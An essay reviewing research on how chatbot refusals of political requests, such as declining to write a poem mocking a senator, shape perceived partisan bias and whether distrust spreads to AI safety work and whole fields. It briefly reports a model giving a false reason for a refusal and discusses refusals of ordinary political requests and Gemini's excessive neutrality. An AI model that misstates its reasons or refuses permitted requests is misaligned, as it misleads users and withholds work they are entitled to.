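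It's less clear that partial compliance would work for political requests. If the chatbot had given Dana a bland poem about her senator instead of declining, she might have been happier at first. But if she then saw a much sharper poem about the senator's rival, she could conclude that the chatbot had protected one of them and hidden it. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study never saw what the chatbot had given anyone else.

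Expectations might also work differently in politics. A conservative who has often heard that chatbots are "woke" may expect a refusal. Going by the experiment, this person should be less disappointed than someone who expected help, but they are probably also more certain that the reason is political bias.

A better explanation from the chatbot could help if the user believes it. But models sometimes give false reasons, as when GPT-4.1 blamed an article's length although it had repeated longer ones. A false reason can do more harm than no reason. If a chatbot tells Dana that it never mocks individual politicians and she then finds that it mocked one yesterday, it will seem to have lied, and she will wonder what the real reason was.

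### What a comparison adds

A single refusal is poor evidence of partisanship. Suppose Dana's senator is a Democrat, and she is considering two explanations: the chatbot shields Democrats, or it is cautious about mocking anyone in office. Both predict the refusal. How far it should change her mind depends on how much better one explanation predicts it than the other:

*odds of partisanship afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the refusal if the chatbot is partisan ÷ probability of the refusal if it is merely cautious)*

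If the probability is 60% in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The refusal shouldn't affect whether someone thinks the chatbot is partisan.

Now suppose Dana asks for a poem about a Republican senator and gets it. A chatbot that shields Democrats might write this poem 90% of the time and a cautious one 40% of the time, so she is 2.25 times as likely to get it if the chatbot is partisan. If she had thought there was a 20% chance that the chatbot was partisan, she should now think it is 36%. The second request gave her evidence because the two kinds of chatbot differ in how likely they are to write the poem.

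The automated judges that Kashif and colleagues tested had the same difficulty with single refusals. One of them, a version of Llama, marked 17 of the 154 refusals as biased, and in 10 of those cases its stated reason was that the refusal itself was unequal service. But with nothing to compare each refusal to, it gave the same reason for refusals about Americans, even though the tested model had refused requests about them less often.

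Users can get a comparison by swapping the names and asking again, or by recalling how the chatbot responded in the past. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), on people who use chatbots for mental health support, treats refusals as part of a developing interaction instead of isolated events, and people who regularly discuss politics with a chatbot probably experience them that way too. Users can also try a competitor, but if Grok writes a poem that Claude declined, this shows only that the two companies have different rules, not that either favours a party.

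The most persuasive comparison is probably a pair of screenshots in which the same chatbot refuses a request about one side's politician and fulfils the same request about the other side's. Anyone can understand it in a few seconds, and it seems to rule out innocent explanations. But somebody selected the pair, which makes it weaker evidence of partisanship than it appears.

Suppose 1,000 people each give a chatbot one pair of mirror-image requests, one right-leaning and one left-leaning, and the chatbot refuses any such request 10% of the time, at random. On average, 820 people will get the same treatment for both requests, 90 will see it refuse only the right-leaning one, and 90 will see it refuse only the left-leaning one. Few people post screenshots of equal treatment. If conservatives share the first 90 unequal pairs and liberals share the other 90, someone who follows mostly conservative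 accounts could see dozens of genuine examples of the chatbot refusing only the right-leaning request, while someone who follows mostly liberal accounts could see just as many of the reverse. Both would have good reason, as far as they could tell, to believe the chatbot was biased against their side.

Readers make a mistake when they treat a shared screenshot like a test they ran themselves. With 1,000 people trying, at least one such pair is almost certain to turn up whether or not the chatbot is partisan, so the ratio in the formula is again close to 1. It would help to know how many people tried and what the others got. There seems to be no count of which refusals people share, so it isn't known how closely real feeds resemble this example.

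Screenshots can still be a useful lead. If a reader repeats each request ten times in fresh conversations and gets ten refusals for one and none for the other, the chatbot is almost certainly treating the two requests differently. A chatbot that was equally likely to refuse either request would produce a split that extreme, in one direction or the other, less than once in 500,000 such tests. The unequal treatment might come from the wording or from something particular to the two politicians, so the reader would need to try other pairs before concluding that the chatbot favours a party.

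Occasionally users can see partisanship in a single response, because the question itself contains a comparison. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, recalls in his essay *AI's Political Architecture* that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini would not choose. Hall cites the response as an example of excessive neutrality, but an admirer of Musk could easily have read it as hostile.

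### How Americans rate the politics of chatbots' answers

A single refusal gives users little information, so their interpretation of it will depend largely on their existing impressions of the chatbot. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured these impressions in 2025. They showed 10,007 Americans anonymized answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Participants compared pairs of answers and judged their slant, giving 180,126 ratings in total, or 18 each.

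The ratings show how Americans perceive the politics of chatbots' answers. No participant had a chatbot refuse a request, such as one for a poem. The ratings are therefore useful background on how Americans might interpret a refusal, but they don't measure that interpretation.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant and found one in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats found one in the models of seven. Participants perceived the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which came closest to neutral. One widely used model came across as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics.

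Participants seemed to judge answers about the death penalty by which arguments they included. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty because this "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and participants rated the answer as left-leaning. They rated a Google answer that gave arguments on both sides as neutral. Participants did not mark everything as left-leaning, since they rated an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

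Westwood and colleagues chose mostly questions like this one, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what matters, so they doubt that participants mistook plain facts for slant. Such questions also have no correct answer against which to check the ratings. A left-leaning average shows that Americans saw the answers as left of what they considered neutral.

The researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. Participants rated all of them except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and they placed Grok, which Elon Musk has promised to make politically neutral, furthest to the left. Participants did not know which company's answer they were reading. Users ordinarily do know, and a Republican who knows that Musk owns Grok might well see less slant in the same words.

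To reduce perceived slant, the researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Their answers then used more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", and participants saw less slant in them. This reduction was largest among Republicans, who also said they would be modestly more interested in using the models in future. Harrison reports that participants considered the neutral answers better and were more likely to trust them.

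These participants were reading answers to open questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, so it doesn't follow that chatbots should handle every political request this way. If a user asks for a speech in favour of the death penalty and gets a careful account of both sides, the chatbot has not done what the user asked, and its reply could look evasive even though the same text could look fair as an answer to an open question.

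### How much the hostile media effect explains

These ratings may reflect the people who gave them more than the chatbots. Partisans on both sides of a conflict can see the same news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In an experiment from the 1980s, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched identical television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports favoured the other side.

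This cannot be the whole explanation, because Republicans should then have seen a left slant in the chatbots' answers and Democrats a right slant. Instead, Democrats as a group mostly saw a left slant, which they had no partisan reason to report. They did so for the models of seven companies in the original study, and for three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party from the later round.

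A weaker version of the effect fits better. Suppose participants rate an answer on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning and negative ones right-leaning, and that partisanship moves each side's rating by two points:

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that a nonpartisan reader would rate 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Answer that a nonpartisan reader would rate +3 | +5 | +1 |

The first row shows the classic hostile media effect. In the second row, both sides see the answer as left-leaning but disagree about how far left it is. The results for most models look like the second row. Partisanship can explain why Republicans saw more slant than Democrats, but not why both saw it on the left. The most likely explanation for that is the content of the answers.

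The numbers in the table are invented, and real partisans may not shift by equal amounts in opposite directions. Democrats might overlook a slant they agree with, in which case the Republican ratings would be closer to a nonpartisan reader's. Independents' ratings are a partial check. In the later round, both independents and Democrats saw less left slant than Republicans did, which suggests that Republicans' ratings include some partisan exaggeration. For the two models in which Democrats saw no left slant, the hostile media effect could explain much more of the disagreement.

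Another possible explanation is that participants of both parties had heard that AI leans left and rated the answers accordingly. This could have shifted all the scores somewhat to the left, but it can't easily explain why answers from OpenAI's models scored so much further left than answers from Google's when both were anonymous.

*AI's Political Architecture* reports that Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. Republicans did rate right-slanted answers higher than other participants did, and Democrats did the same for left-slanted ones. The overall preference for answers without a slant is also evidence against the idea that people call any answer biased unless it favors their side.

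The hostile media effect may be stronger for refusals than for answers. A Democrat reading an answer about the death penalty can notice that the conservative arguments are missing, but "I can't help with that" gives a partisan reader little evidence against a first suspicion of bias. If a chatbot refused to write a joke about the president for both a Republican and a Democrat, each might decide that it favored the other side. This is plausible, but the ratings of answers can't confirm it.

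### The missing experiment

None of these studies both varied the politics of a refused request and asked people why they thought the chatbot had refused. Zheng and colleagues used requests about offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. Nahar and colleagues avoided political topics. Pasch had data on how people voted but not on their reasons, and Westwood and colleagues covered politics but didn't look at refusals.

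The experiment would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could show each participant one refusal of a request to mock a politician, and randomly vary three things:

- whether the politician is a Republican or a Democrat
- whether the chatbot gives no reason, a lack of ability, a company rule or a moral objection
- whether participants see only the refusal, or also see the chatbot fulfil or refuse the mirror-image request

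That makes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 versions. With 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats for each, the researchers would need 4,800 people, fewer than half as many as Westwood and colleagues recruited. They should ask participants to explain the refusal in their own words before showing them any list of motives, because a list that includes "political bias" would suggest that explanation. Another group could see a refusal to help with something nonpolitical, like cheating in a video game, to show how often people suspect political motives even then.

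The competing explanations predict different results. If the hostile media effect is the stronger influence, Republicans and Democrats will each suspect bias mainly when the chatbot protects someone from the other party. If chatbots' reputation for leaning left matters more, people in both parties will be more suspicious of a refusal that protects a Democrat. If moral language is the problem, suspicion should fall when the chatbot cites a company rule instead. And if people mostly rely on comparisons, few will mention politics until they see the chatbot fulfil an equivalent request about the other party.

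The people who see the chatbot refuse both requests may be the most informative group. If their suspicion disappears, developers could reduce it by treating the two sides alike and letting users see this. If many Republicans still call the refusal partisan after seeing the chatbot protect a Republican in the same words, closing the refusal gap would do little to change their minds.

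## Experiments on how distrust spreads from a chatbot to AI and to whole fields

A user who decides that a chatbot favours the other party may distrust only that chatbot, or may also come to distrust other chatbots, AI in general, or the people who work on AI safety. An experiment with ChatGPT has measured the first step in this process. The best evidence on the later steps comes from Americans who learned that a scientific journal had endorsed Joe Biden, and from others who read about failures of government software.

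### Warning people that ChatGPT is biased against them

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4, had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

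Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

1. a waiting screen with no information
2. a general caution that no AI system is perfectly neutral, although companies try to reduce bias
3. a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so its answers might too
4. a similar warning, plus a photograph and some facts connecting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with the other party

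In the fourth condition, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. These statements about Altman were true, but the two parties read opposite claims about the training data, and the researchers told everyone afterwards that research on the direction of bias was inconclusive. The experiment therefore changed the chatbot's perceived slant without changing the chatbot itself.

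In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points. Among people who saw the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86. The loss of persuasion is the difference as a share of the control group's change:

*(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 0.34 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%*

The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 40%. With the weaker warning, agreement fell by 0.93, or about 23%, so the material about Altman may have added little. The general caution had almost no effect. It seems to bother people much more to hear that AI is biased against their own side than to hear that it is imperfect.

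In the transcripts, people who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more, but showed little sign of dismissing ChatGPT or losing interest. 72% of ChatGPT's original persuasive effect remained.

The stronger warning also affected answers to more general questions. The table gives each effect in standard deviations (*d*), a unit based on how much people's answers vary:

| Question | Effect of the stronger warning (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
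|---|---|---|
| How persuasive were ChatGPT's arguments? | −0.31 | −0.42 to −0.21 |
| How likely are you to use ChatGPT again to challenge your opinions? | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.10 |
| How much do you trust AI chatbots to give you reliable information? | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.04 |
| How far should policymakers use AI tools to get information? | −0.24 | −0.35 to −0.13 |

The warning had a small effect on trust. If answers follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report less trust than one from the control group about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The question was about "artificial intelligence chatbots, like ChatGPT", so it measures some spread beyond one product, but not trust in AI as a whole. Participants had answered a question about trust in AI before the experiment, and some may have wanted to be consistent with that answer, which would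 make the effect look smaller.

The effect on support for policymakers' use of AI was more than twice as large, perhaps because a biased source seems more dangerous in Congress than at home. This outcome is the furthest removed from the chatbot, but its implications for AI safety work are unclear. People who want politicians to rely less on AI want caution, so they might well want more testing of AI too.

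Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings raised this suspicion in both parties, and the remaining difference between the parties was not statistically significant. The warnings reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness somewhat more among Democrats, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.40).

The experiment was too small to show that the parties react equally. With roughly 270 people from each party in each condition, it could reliably detect only a difference between the parties of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The warning's average effect on the belief was 0.22, so one party could have reacted a good deal more than the other without the test detecting it.

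The main limitation for AI safety is that participants read a warning about ChatGPT, which engaged fully with everyone, and never experienced a refusal. The warning was more like an elite cue than an experience with a chatbot, and in it participants read outright what Dana, the hypothetical user whose chatbot would not mock a senator, had to infer. A single refusal would probably affect trust less, though a user who met refusals every week for a year might end up more distrustful than someone who read a paragraph once. DiGiuseppe and Robison also asked nothing about safety research, testing bodies or the regulation of AI, and they measured everything within minutes of the warning.

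### People can notice bias and still trust the chatbot

One experiment suggests that noticing bias may not protect people from it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5, a model now obsolete, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants divided a city's budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, then discussed their plan with the model. On average, Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 percentage points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised veterans' services' by 5.5.

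About 54% of the people who used a biased version recognized that it was biased, and the model influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. The 28% loss of persuasion that DiGiuseppe and Robison found seems to contradict this, but their result deserves more weight because they assigned the warning at random to a much larger sample. Fisher and colleagues did not control who noticed the bias, and people who notice it may differ in other ways from those who don't. They also had only about 190 people to compare, and acknowledge that they could have missed a real difference. Both experiments indicate that a chatbot can keep most of its influence over people who think it is biased.

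Influence is also different from trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with a chatbot that took the user's side in a personal conflict. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but not how much it swayed them. So a user who still follows a chatbot's advice after a partisan-looking refusal may nonetheless trust it less.

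People can come to trust a chatbot more while looking for its faults. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair responses. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found anything wrong.

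The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that participants often looked for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. It describes a user who checks whether the chatbot will provide a bomb recipe and takes its refusal as a reason to trust it.

Tolsdorf and colleagues compare ratings before and after the task, so part of the increase may come from spending time with a helpful chatbot. That effect would still be relevant to political refusals, because most people who meet one also get help with emails, recipes and homework from the same chatbot, and this help may restore some of the trust they lost.

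Survey results are similar but can't separate cause from effect. Chen, Deng and Ahmed (2026), in *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption*, found that frequent users of ChatGPT trusted it more for political information, and that people who saw language models as a threat trusted it less. Use may build trust, or people who already trust ChatGPT may use it more. The link between perceived threat and lower trust was stronger among liberals than among conservatives, which suggests that distrust of chatbots has sources other than the belief that they are "woke".

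People who distrust one chatbot may also simply switch to another. In five studies with 3,293 participants in the United States and Germany, *When AI is (not) in your camp* found that conservatives trusted conservative chatbots more and liberals trusted liberal ones more. Trust in a chatbot and willingness to use it also rose when the researchers directly increased how similar it seemed to the user.

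### From one journal to scientists in general

The closest measurement of distrust spreading from an institution to its whole field comes from a study of trust in science. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested in the summer of 2021 how Americans reacted to learning this. Half of the participants saw a screenshot and read a summary of the endorsement, which criticized Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covers 3,885 people, of whom 1,536 supported Trump.

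All participants then rated how well informed and how unbiased they thought *Nature* was, and answered the same two questions about "US scientists". Among Trump supporters, the endorsement had these effects, in standard deviations:

| | Trust in *Nature* | Trust in US scientists | Scientists' loss as a share of *Nature*'s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | −0.854 | −0.130 | 15% |
| Unbiased | −0.633 | −0.161 | 25% |

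Trump supporters lost a great deal of trust in *Nature*, but their trust in scientists generally fell by at most a quarter as much. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose slightly on one of the two questions, and their trust in scientists did not change significantly.

The distrust affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. In the control group, 37.1% of Trump supporters asked for the *Nature* article. The endorsement reduced that share by 14.2 percentage points, or 38%. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so the information could have been useful to them.

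Participants also read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement, however, were not significantly less likely to believe the statement or to believe in human-caused climate change. Many of them presumably already had firm opinions on climate change, which learning about the endorsement was unlikely to alter.

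The evidence for the wider loss of trust is also weaker than the evidence about the journal. The confidence interval for scientists' knowledge runs from −0.234 to −0.026, so the true effect could be close to zero. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the strong effect on trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in the scientific community had fallen.

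Zhang expects the spread to be smaller for less famous journals, because people may treat *Nature* as a typical example of science. They probably see ChatGPT as a typical chatbot in the same way. But *Nature* openly endorsed a candidate. Declining to write a poem is less explicit, and many users will attribute the refusal to caution or a bad product, so it should damage trust less than the endorsement did, both in the chatbot and in anything beyond it.

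Expectations also made a large difference. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who had been sure it had made one. This suggests that people were reacting to new information, not just in a worse mood after reading about politics. If the same is true of chatbots, a partisan-looking refusal should do the least additional harm among people who already consider chatbots left-leaning, because they would learn little from it, though their trust may already be low. Westwood and colleagues found that this group includes many Democrats as well as Republicans.

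### From one AI system to another

AI systems may differ from groups of people, such as *Nature* and US scientists, because people tend to think of AI systems as all alike. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on how people respond when they learn that an AI system has made a mistake.

In the first study, participants read an article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky would get such calculations wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues call this greater tendency to generalize from an algorithm's failure "algorithmic transference".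 They found it again in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

Participants also considered algorithms much more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this perception statistically accounted for most of the effect. Scores on a 16-question AI knowledge test made no difference.

Two simple changes removed the effect:

- When participants read that different states used different contractors, and that the algorithms had little in common, their rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for a person.
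- When a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help, the rating was 4.30, against 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone.

Longoni and colleagues also found that an AI failure at one agency reduced trust in an uninvolved agency that used AI for the same job. In one study, participants read that a police department's system for preventing child abuse had failed. They rated their trust in a different police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm, and at 4.02 if it relied on a person.

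Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the comparison shows how much further people generalize from a machine's failure than from a person's. It does not measure how much the failure reduced trust overall. Every failure was also a clear mistake, such as a wrong calculation or a false accusation of fraud. The researchers leave open what happens when it is unclear whether the system made a mistake. Political refusals are nearly always unclear in this way, because some users see them as censorship and others as good manners.

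In a further study, participants generalized less when the article attributed the mistake to a brand (4.21) than when it attributed it to an algorithm (5.14), and they assumed that a brand's mistakes were mainly the work of people. If the same holds for refusals, a user who thinks "AI is biased" should expect bias from every chatbot. One who instead blames the people at the company has less reason to suspect a competitor, but more reason to suspect those people's other work, including their safety research.

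### When distrust should spread to AI safety work

A simple model brings these results together. Suppose a person has some idea of how trustworthy a product is, and of how trustworthy a related field is, but is unsure about both. If the person learns something that lowers their trust in the product, standard Bayesian reasoning (with normally distributed beliefs) gives this change for the field:

*change in trust in the field = ρ × (uncertainty about the field ÷ uncertainty about the product) × change in trust in the product*

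Here ρ is the correlation the person expects between the two. It is 0 if they think they can learn nothing about the field from the product, and 1 if they think the two always go together.

Suppose Dana's trust in her chatbot falls by two points on a ten-point scale. If ρ is 0.25 and she is equally unsure about the chatbot and about AI safety research, her trust in the research falls by half a point. If she knows the research well enough to be half as unsure about it as about the chatbot, her trust in it falls by a quarter of a point. If the company's use of the word "safety" has led her to expect a correlation of 0.5, and she knows little about the research, her trust in it falls by a full point.

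A shared label should therefore make distrust spread further, and "safety" is a particularly broad label. In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe that discussions of chatbot safety often centre on fairness, trust and risk. A user who thinks a chatbot is politically unfair could reasonably call that a safety problem or conclude that "safety" caused the unfairness. Only the second conclusion gives the user a reason to distrust AI safety work.

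Distrust should spread in a similar way within a single organization, and with better justification. If a company applies its refusal rules dishonestly, its reports on whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon deserve more scrutiny. The same inference is much weaker for a university laboratory or government testing body that had no part in writing the rules, provided the user knows they are separate.

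People who know little about a field are more uncertain about it, and so more ready to judge it by a single example. Most people have never read a safety evaluation, so this lack of knowledge is probably common. Results from technology workers in the study of disability benefits and similar systems suggest that general knowledge of AI may not help much. Knowing how AI systems, or the organizations that test them, differ from one another seems more useful.

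How far distrust spreads may also depend on the kind of failure. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reprints the abstract of a study in which people drew overly broad conclusions when an AI failed at something humans find easy. Most people can easily write a short joke about a senator, so a user who sees a chatbot fail to produce one may conclude that it is generally poor, although a model that refuses a joke can still be excellent at chemistry. That user would distrust the chatbot's competence but would not necessarily think it was partisan.

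Distrust should spread least when the user can see clear differences between the chatbot and the field. The second change that Longoni and colleagues tested, human oversight, is encouraging for AI safety work, much of which consists of people checking what AI systems do. If oversight stops people from generalizing an AI failure, they may exempt the overseers from their distrust of AI, or even value them more.

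The model covers only trust. Support for regulation could rise as trust in a company's safety team falls, so answers to a single question about "AI safety" might not change even if a refusal had altered both.

I would guess that trust falls most for the chatbot, then for its developer's safety work, then for other companies' chatbots, and least for independent safety research. No experiment has tested this order.

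### How many people a direct test would need

A direct test would show one group of people a partisan-looking refusal and another group an ordinary answer, and then ask both about AI safety work. It would need to be large, because the effect is likely to be small. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²*

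where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

Researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of 0.10, the size of the fall in trust that DiGiuseppe and Robison found, and about 6,280 per group to detect an effect of 0.05. If half the public would otherwise answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, an effect of 0.10 would change that share by about four percentage points, and an effect of 0.05 by about two.

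The real effect could be smaller still. If a refusal lowered trust in chatbots by 0.10 and a fifth of this reached AI safety work, roughly the proportion in the *Nature* experiment, the effect would be 0.02. An effect that small would change the answer to that yes-or-no question by less than one percentage point, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people per group. These figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because *Nature* is a single journal while "AI chatbots" is already a broad category.

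The average effect will also be diluted if some participants don't read the refusal as partisan. If only 40% do, and the refusal lowers trust by 0.10 among them and not at all among the rest, the average effect is 0.04. The researchers would then need about 9,800 people per group to detect it. They could reduce the dilution by showing the chatbot's answers to both requests, so that participants see it refuse only one side, instead of showing a single refusal.

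Researchers can save money by asking participants about AI safety work before the experiment, preferably a few weeks earlier so that they don't simply repeat their answers. If the earlier answers explain half of the variation in the later ones, the required sample halves, to about 785 people per group for an effect of 0.10 and 3,140 for 0.05. This is largely how DiGiuseppe and Robison could detect a change of 0.10 in trust with about 536 people per group.

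Comparing the parties requires a larger sample. To detect a difference of 0.10 between the effects on Republicans and Democrats, the researchers would need about 6,280 people per group, half from each party, because they would be comparing two estimates, each based on half the sample.

A null result from a small study would be weak evidence that there is no effect. With 500 people per group and no earlier answers to adjust for, researchers would detect a true effect of 0.05 only about 12% of the time. A null result with 6,280 people per group would be far more informative, and a study of that size need not be very expensive. At the $12–13 an hour that DiGiuseppe and Robison paid, a ten-minute survey of 12,560 people would cost roughly $26,000 before the recruitment company's fees.

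## What happened when social media moderation was seen as partisan

Nobody has run that experiment on AI safety work, but something similar has happened on social media. Platforms removed posts and accounts, many conservatives saw the removals as partisan, and the accusation damaged a small field of academic research that most users had probably never heard of. One case can't show that the same will happen with chatbots, but it is some evidence of how distrust spreads from a product to a research field.

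### From a blocked link to a closed research centre

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter stopped users from posting links to it, citing a rule against hacked material. The company lifted the block within about two days, and Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, later called it a mistake.

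In January 2021, after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol, Twitter banned Trump permanently and Facebook suspended his account. According to AllSides' *Republicans, Democrats at odds over social media companies banning Trump* (2021), a Pew survey that month found that 58% of adults supported the bans and that the parties were sharply divided.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. That December he gave internal documents to several journalists, who published them as the "Twitter Files". The documents showed employees arguing over the laptop decision and handling requests from political campaigns and government agencies. Some of the journalists concluded that officials, platforms and academics were working together to suppress conservative opinion, and they called this the "Censorship Industrial Complex".

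The academics they had in mind included the Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped run the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020. The project's researchers tracked false claims about voting and sometimes reported posts to the platforms. In 2023, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded documents from Stanford and other institutions. That May, America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, filed a class action against the researchers. The group's announcement of a procedural win, *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council*, describes the project as a "mass-surveillance and censorship program".

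By June 2024, the observatory's founding director had left, Stanford had let other contracts lapse, and the election research had ended. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which strongly favours the researchers, blames the litigation. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the centre under outside pressure and said the founding grants were running out. Both accounts could be partly right, because the prospect of paying legal costs may have deterred new donors.

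On 7 January 2025, Meta announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system already used on X (formerly Twitter), in which users write and rate corrections. Two weeks later, Trump returned to office and signed an order against "federal censorship". In *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) argues that the censorship theory was the pretext for much of what followed. The government closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and gutted election-security work at its cybersecurity agency, CISA. DiResta worked at the observatory and was a defendant in the class action.

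The theory has done badly in court. In June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out a related case against the Biden administration, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. In July 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana dismissed the class action on similar grounds, and on 24 November an appeals court agreed. One plaintiff, Jill Hines, had argued that the partnership drew Facebook's attention to her post about COVID-19 rules. According to the ruling, as quoted by DiResta, the post was one of more than 200 items that the Democratic National Committee had sent to the partnership. The researchers' records marked Hines's COVID-19 posts as outside their subject, and Facebook left the post up. The plaintiffs found no message about Hines between the partnership and Facebook.

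The Trump administration, however, settled *Missouri v. Biden*, the suit behind the Supreme Court case, in March 2026. Under the settlement, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA may not threaten five platforms with punishment to make them remove protected speech, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. They may still share information with the platforms and say that a post is wrong. The ban lasts ten years, according to The Washington Times (2026). When it announced the settlement, the Justice Department (2026) stated as fact that the Biden administration had coerced the companies. This statement is weak evidence of coercion, because by then the government agreed with the plaintiffs and no court had to decide the question.

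A visa policy is a newer threat to researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* says the policy denies visas to foreign researchers, fact-checkers and content moderation staff, or deports them, because of their work. The institute represents the researchers who sued over it in March 2026. A judge suspended the policy in July, and Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that the judge thought the researchers would probably prove that it unlawfully punished people for their views.

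Trump's own officials have also been accused of censorship. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) covers an April ruling against officials who had pressed platforms to remove speech. The government agreed in November, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*, to stop censoring a Facebook group and an app that reported on the public activity of immigration agents.

### What Americans believed

Pew has asked Americans several times whether social media companies probably censor political views they object to. Fortune's *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views* (2018), Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) and Pew Research Center itself give these shares who said yes, with independents counted under the party they lean towards:

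| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 85% | 62% | 23 points | 72% |
| 2020 | 90% | 59% | 31 points | 73% |
| 2024 | 93% | 74% | 19 points | 83% |

The 2020 survey was published in August, two months before Twitter blocked the Hunter Biden laptop story. Nine in ten Republicans already believed that social media sites censored political views, so the blocking of that story, the Trump ban and the Twitter Files together can have raised the share by only about three points. They may have made people angrier or more certain, but a yes-or-no question would not measure that.

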